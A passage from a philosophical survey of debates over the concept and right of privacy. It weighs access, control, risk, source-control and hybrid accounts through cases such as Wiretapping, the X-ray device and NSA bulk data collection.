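Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also accuse Lundgren of failing the test that Lundgren set for them. On the risk view, access is not necessary for a violation of the right, and it isn't sufficient either, because people sometimes share information willingly. They can't see how the right to privacy is then still connected to the concept of privacy. But the two are connected, since the risk in question is a risk of losing privacy. Lundgren (2026), in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, still defends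 the view and argues that the same relation holds between other values and the rights that protect them.

Munch raises a stronger objection in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*. In Munch's example, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. There was almost no chance that she would learn anything true, yet she seems to violate Linda's right. This is a problem for the risk view if access means gaining knowledge, as Munch assumes, but the view can easily explain the violation if reading the pages already counts as access.

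### The withdrawn verdict

If the neighbor at the window merely tried to violate your right and failed, the same seems true of Smith. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept this in footnote 13 of their reply. When they wrote the original paper, they weren't fully convinced that a violation requires actual access. They now think that violating someone's right to privacy requires a loss of privacy, so they no longer believe that Smith violates Jones's right. They still think he wrongs Jones. Following a suggestion from Lundgren, they say that Smith tries to violate the right and fails, but that the attempt itself is wrong.

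The footnote conflicts with the main text of the reply, where Mainz and Uhrenfeldt call Wiretapping a paradigmatic violation, doubt that many people would deny this, and say that the case still counts against the original access theories. If Smith doesn't violate Jones's right, those theories were correct about Wiretapping. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt can still say that Smith wrongs Jones, but so can an access theorist. Macnish had said the same of the spy who aims a laser microphone at a couple's window and hears only music.

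In his doctoral thesis, submitted that same month, Mainz still defends the control account in terms of Negative Control. This is consistent with footnote 13 only if people never lose Negative Control unless someone gets access.

The table applies Negative Control #2, without condition (iii), to the main cases. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt discuss both versions of Wiretapping #2, but they don't apply the new definition to the original Wiretapping case, so the table's verdict on that case is an inference from the definitions.

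| Case | Outcome of the attempt | Does the person keep Negative Control #2? | Violation on the revised control account? | Violation on the access account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray device, not yet aimed | No attempt | Yes, by (i) | No | No |
| X-ray device, aimed at you at home | Succeeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wiretapping, with Jones on vacation | Fails because the line is silent | Apparently, by (ii) | Apparently not | No |
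| Wiretapping #2, button pressed | Fails because Jones blocks it | Yes, by (ii) | No | No |
| Wiretapping #2, button not pressed, with calls to hear | Succeeds | No | Yes | Yes |

In Wiretapping, Smith makes an attempt, so condition (i) is false, and whether Jones keeps control depends on why Smith fails. Jones didn't go on vacation to escape the tap, and Smith's device works, so neither Jones's efforts nor Smith's incompetence seems to explain the failure. Jones's absence looks like a random circumstance, like the lightning. The broken tap in the other version is an even clearer example, since Mainz and Uhrenfeldt described the malfunction as random in 2020. They held then that a person can lose Negative Control even when mere circumstances prevent access, and their case against the access account depended on that claim. Jones apparently keeps his control under the new definition, so the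 original test case no longer separates the two accounts.

One could object that a planned vacation isn't random. Mainz does consider a reading on which Jones loses control because nothing he did on purpose made Smith fail. But that reading leaves out the clause about random circumstances, and Mainz says this result would count against the definition anyway, since it isn't at all clear that Jones has lost any privacy.

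The definitions might still give different results in other cases. Suppose a police officer stops your neighbor on his way to your window. You did nothing to prevent him, he wasn't incompetent, and an officer on patrol is hardly a random circumstance. On a strict reading, condition (ii) is false, so you lose Negative Control although nobody has seen you. The control account then implies a violation, but footnote 13 rules out a violation because you have lost no privacy. To make the definition fit the footnote, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt would have to add other people's help to the list of reasons for failure.

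## Mainz's turn to access and the later debate, 2021 onward

In June 2021, a few weeks before the reply to Munch and Lundgren came out, *Res Publica* accepted a paper that Mainz wrote alone. In it, he defends an access account of the concept of privacy, not of the right to privacy. He first gives the control theory the best available definition of control, then tries to show that the improved theory turns into the access theory.

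Mainz discusses David Matheson's formula, on which you have privacy from another person about some fact if and only if you control whether that person knows it. He goes through eight counterexamples from the literature, including cases of voluntary divulgence and threatened loss, and argues that none works if "control" means Negative Control.

The man in Parent's example who tells a friend everything gives up Negative Control, because condition (iii) requires that he not voluntarily let the friend have the information. The answer to Thomson's X-ray device is the same as in 2020. Until the neighbor tries to look, you have lost only Republican Control, so you have lost no privacy. Some of the other examples rely on Positive Control. Steve Matthews described a man who loses the power of speech just before telling his friends about his love life. He can't share the information, but he has lost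 no privacy and still has Negative Control.

### The collapse

Mainz then asks how anyone could lose Negative Control. A hacker might break into your online diary, or you might send the hacker a copy. Either way, the hacker gets access to the diary. So if control means Negative Control, the control theory implies a loss of privacy only when the access theory does too.

Mainz calls this a collapse in a weak sense: the two theories give the same verdicts about the cases, though perhaps for different reasons. An access theorist can now claim that access explains every loss of privacy and that control explains nothing further. The matching verdicts don't prove this, since a control theorist could claim the reverse. But the definition of Negative Control favors Mainz. If lightning stops the hacker, you keep Negative Control through nothing you did or could have done, and the only apparent explanation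 is that nobody read the diary.

A reviewer objected that the result is uninteresting because it is built into the definition. Mainz replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because a control theorist who wants to avoid all the classic counterexamples has to define control so that losing it entails access. Removing the parts of the definition that create this entailment brings back some of the counterexamples.

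The reply is fair, but much depends on the counterexamples. Voluntary divulgence cases rest on the assumption that you lose privacy when others learn something about you, even if you wanted them to, and threatened loss cases on the assumption that you lose none while nobody learns anything. Anyone who accepts both assumptions in general already accepts the access theory, so a control theory designed to respect them unsurprisingly matches it. The argument has less force against Inness, who thinks that you lose no privacy by confiding in a friend.

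The match is also less complete than Mainz says. The argument shows, at most, that losing Negative Control always involves access, not that access always involves losing Negative Control. The pedestrian who picks up a windblown diary and can't avoid reading a few lines hasn't tried to read it, and the owner hasn't let anyone do so. The owner therefore keeps Negative Control as defined, although on the access theory she has lost some privacy. The same is true when people stumble on the stream from a couple's forgotten webcam. But these cases don't help the control theorist, because it is more natural to say the couple has lost privacy.

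### What the collapse does to the right

Mainz doesn't extend the collapse to the right to privacy, but the extension follows once the authors adopt Negative Control #2. AA4 differs from CA4 only in requiring actual access. If people lose Negative Control only when an attempt succeeds, that requirement is redundant, and the same acts count as violations under both definitions, apart from odd cases like the passing police officer.

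The control account still differs from Lundgren's simpler schema, which mentions only access. Read strictly, the schema implies that the pedestrian violates the diary owner's right, but the control account does not. This is an advantage for the control account, but an access theorist can gain it too by requiring that the violator be responsible for getting access.

In his doctoral thesis, Mainz combines an access theory of privacy with the control account of the right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt are correct that the two are consistent. But if every violation also requires a loss of privacy, as they came to think, the combination achieves little, because the control right forbids nothing that an access right wouldn't. If violations don't require a loss of privacy, the control right can forbid some things that an access right wouldn't, as it did in 2020, but its defenders have to explain what makes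 it a right to *privacy*.

In *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, Munch and Mainz (2023) explicitly assume that a privacy wrong requires a loss of privacy. Klemens Kappel, whom they quote, thinks instead that privacy wrongs depend on how someone tries to find things out, regardless of what they learn. On such a view, Smith could violate Jones's right by tapping Jones's phone line even if no one spoke on it. Munch and Mainz reply that Kappel needs to explain what these wrongs have to do with privacy, and that they know of no convincing explanation. Lundgren's risk view suggests one, since it prohibits endangering the condition that the right protects.

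Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, discusses Kappel's example in which you break into your neighbor Adam's house and read a letter. Because your German is poor, you conclude that Adam belongs to a neo-Nazi party, when the letter actually rejects an application for membership. Kappel says that you have violated Adam's privacy without reducing it, because your belief is false. Schneider rejects both this separation of violation from reduction and an explanation in terms of control. Schneider proposes two alternatives, one of which is to treat such cases as attempted privacy violations. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt now classify the wiretap in the same way.

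### Control without choice

Some control theories escape the collapse. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, argues that control over information doesn't require a choice about whether others learn it. Menges draws on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about moral responsibility. In one version, a neurosurgeon secretly puts a chip in a man's brain. The chip will make him vote for Obama if he shows any inclination to vote for someone else. The man votes for Obama for his own reasons, and the chip never intervenes. He couldn't have voted otherwise, but he still seems responsible for his vote, because it came from him.

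Menges adapts Macnish's diary case. The stranger in the coffee shop has firmly decided to read the last entry before three o'clock, and she is too strong for the owner to stop her. At five to three the owner returns and, unaware of her plan, asks her to read it. The owner never had a choice about whether she would learn the entry's contents, but was still the source of her learning them. Menges calls this source control, and he holds that you have privacy regarding a piece of information if you are the right kind of source whenever it flows to others.

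What makes someone the right kind of source remains open. Menges uses Frankfurt's idea as an illustration. On this idea, the flow must come from a desire that you have and want to have. Another model is informed consent in medicine, which requires patients to understand what is at issue and agree voluntarily.

The source control theory differs from the access theory when people share information freely. If the diary's owner asks a stranger to look at the last entry, and the stranger had no plan to read the diary, the access theory implies that the owner loses privacy and the source control theory doesn't. Menges finds it more intuitive that no privacy is lost, but acknowledges that Macnish has the opposite intuition.

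On stored data, however, source control gives the same result as the access theory. Suppose the NSA's records would reveal that Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. Until someone at the agency looks, Anna can still be the one to tell them, so she has lost no privacy. Menges therefore thinks the agency's director at the time, Keith Alexander, was right to say that collection alone didn't diminish anyone's privacy. Since Menges stipulates that the right to privacy is a right to have privacy in this sense, a control theorist here reaches the opposite of the 2020 verdict on the NSA. Menges still thinks the collection may have been illegitimate, because it exposed people to a greater risk of access and gave the agency power over them, for instance if machines analyze the data for targeted political campaigns.

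### The glass houses

Mainz agrees that source control doesn't collapse into access, but he rejects it because it implies that you could voluntarily tell every living person everything about yourself and still keep all your privacy, as long as you were the right kind of source.

In an example called Moving Day, outsiders are wiretapping all the residents of Private Ville, who live in brick houses, against their will. The residents then all choose to move into houses made of thin, transparent glass. The wiretapping stops, but the same outsiders now stand in front of the houses to watch and listen, and anyone else who walks by can do the same. The residents know this. If they exercise source control in choosing to live this way, they had no privacy at home before the move and have full privacy after it, even though more people can now see and hear them. Mainz finds this very strange.

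Menges, in *Three Control Views on Privacy*, doesn't discuss the Private Ville example but says more about people who reveal things freely. When the soccer player Thomas Hitzlsperger came out as gay in 2014, one could say that he invited the public into his private realm without giving up privacy. Menges suggests that disclosure nonetheless seems to affect privacy because it threatens your future privacy, since the people you tell can pass the information on. This explanation is reasonable for confiding in a stranger who might gossip, but less satisfying for Private Ville, where the residents supposedly have full privacy while a crowd is looking at them.

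The example leaves out a distinction that Mainz relies on elsewhere, between having privacy and having one's right to privacy respected. On Moving Day, the people who were spying on the residents against their will stop. Others now treat the residents' right to privacy better, even though the residents may have less privacy than before. Source control gives a strange account of how much privacy the residents have, but a sensible account of whether anyone is wronging them.

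In the same paper, Menges criticizes the authors' 2020 definition of Negative Control as an ability. You can lose an ability before anyone tests it. If someone slips a truth drug into your drink, you become unable to keep secrets, even if nobody asks you anything. The authors had answered Thomson by saying that you lose Negative Control only when somebody makes an attempt, so that answer is false. This is a good objection to the original definition. The revised definition avoids it only because it no longer treats control as an ability.

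### A control account of the right itself

Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, turns from the concept of privacy to the right to privacy. On the Deep Self View, other people owe it to you not to make personal information about you flow unless the flow expresses your deep self and doesn't conflict with it. Your deep self consists of your stable intrinsic desires, which are long-lasting desires for things for their own sake. The obligation is pro tanto, and you can waive the right.

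Menges no longer appeals to desires that you also want to have, because this asks too much of small children. A three-year-old with chickenpox loves being nursed by her grandfather but has never reflected on her desire for it. On the earlier view, her father would infringe her right to privacy by telling her grandfather that she is ill. Denying her the right would be no better, since strangers could then post naked photos of her without infringing any right to privacy. She does have stable intrinsic desires, and the disclosure to her grandfather expresses them.

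The requirement that a flow not conflict with the deep self matters when a person has competing desires. Yella wants to fight discrimination against gay people by being open about her homosexuality, but she also deeply wants to avoid suffering that discrimination herself. A friend who tells others that she is gay, hoping to help the cause, infringes her right unless she has waived it.

This account of the right is an alternative to Negative Control, and it isn't simply an access account, because it makes the wrong depend on how the flow relates to what you care about. But it doesn't restore the 2020 argument. Menges says that the neighbor with the X-ray device infringes no right until he learns something, and the same reasoning applies to Smith, because nothing about Jones flows along a silent line.

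### What counts as access

The debate so far had said little about what access is. Munch and Mainz, formerly on opposite sides, take up this question together. They say the common view is that you lose privacy when someone forms a warranted belief about your personal matters, roughly a belief based on good evidence. They argue that you can lose privacy even if no one forms such a belief. Suppose a drunk man X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photo of her. She loses privacy, they argue, even if he dismisses what he sees and forms no belief about it because he knows that he often hallucinates when drunk.

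Someone who knows two facts about you may reduce your privacy by correctly inferring a third without perceiving anything new, so perception alone can't explain every loss of privacy either. Munch and Mainz therefore defend the Hybrid View, which holds that you have privacy regarding a personal matter, with respect to another person, if and only if that person has no warranted belief about it and isn't perceiving it.

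The Hybrid View explains why it is wrong to look twice. If someone X-rays your safe, learns everything in it, and then X-rays it again, they may learn nothing from the second look. On the Hybrid View, you still lose privacy again because they perceive the contents again. The view also supports the access theorist's reply to Moore's forgetful onlooker, since perceiving the contents is already access. Control theorists can also adopt the Hybrid View as an account of what people are supposed to control.

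### Stored data and software

Munch and Mainz don't discuss bulk collection, but their view implies that you lose no privacy if nobody opens your stored messages or forms a belief based on them. Looking at the data isn't always enough to reduce your privacy. They hold that someone who opens a diary in a language they don't understand perceives signs on a page but not what the diary conveys, and an analyst looking at encrypted text would be in the same position. But an analyst who never opens your messages does reduce your privacy if they read a program's well-founded conclusion that you are ill and come to believe it.

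In the thesis, Mainz defends a view its summary calls controversial, that inferring new personal information doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy if the information behind the inference was obtained legitimately. On this view, if Facebook legitimately knows who your friends are and how they lean politically, it can infer your politics from that without violating your right or theirs.

Macnish thinks nobody loses privacy when only software reads the data, because computers don't understand what the information means. Munch and Mainz are "not entirely sure" that he is right. They claim only that ordinary human perception can reduce privacy, and they leave open whether a machine's perception, or a machine state that works like belief, could do so too. The Hybrid View therefore doesn't settle whether an automated search through everyone's email reduces everyone's privacy.

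Menges's position is harder to classify. In the 2020 paper, Menges says that information in an unread database hasn't flowed to anyone. But in a footnote to the later paper on three control views, he says that data flow as soon as they move away from their source, like a trickle of water from a spring, even without a receiver. On that definition, copying someone's emails into a database seems to count as a flow, and since the NSA didn't ask, the person wasn't the right kind of source. Source control would then support the 2020 verdict on the NSA after all, but it would have trouble with the wider claim that you keep your privacy as long as nobody learns anything.

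According to the 2024 paper, reading an email makes the information in it flow, because the information goes from unknown to known. But the paper also quotes Helen Nissenbaum's broader description of flow as a transfer from one party to another. Menges leaves the details of the Snowden case for later work. An agency infringes the right to privacy if it makes information flow regardless of a person's deep self, and endangers the right if it only risks doing so.
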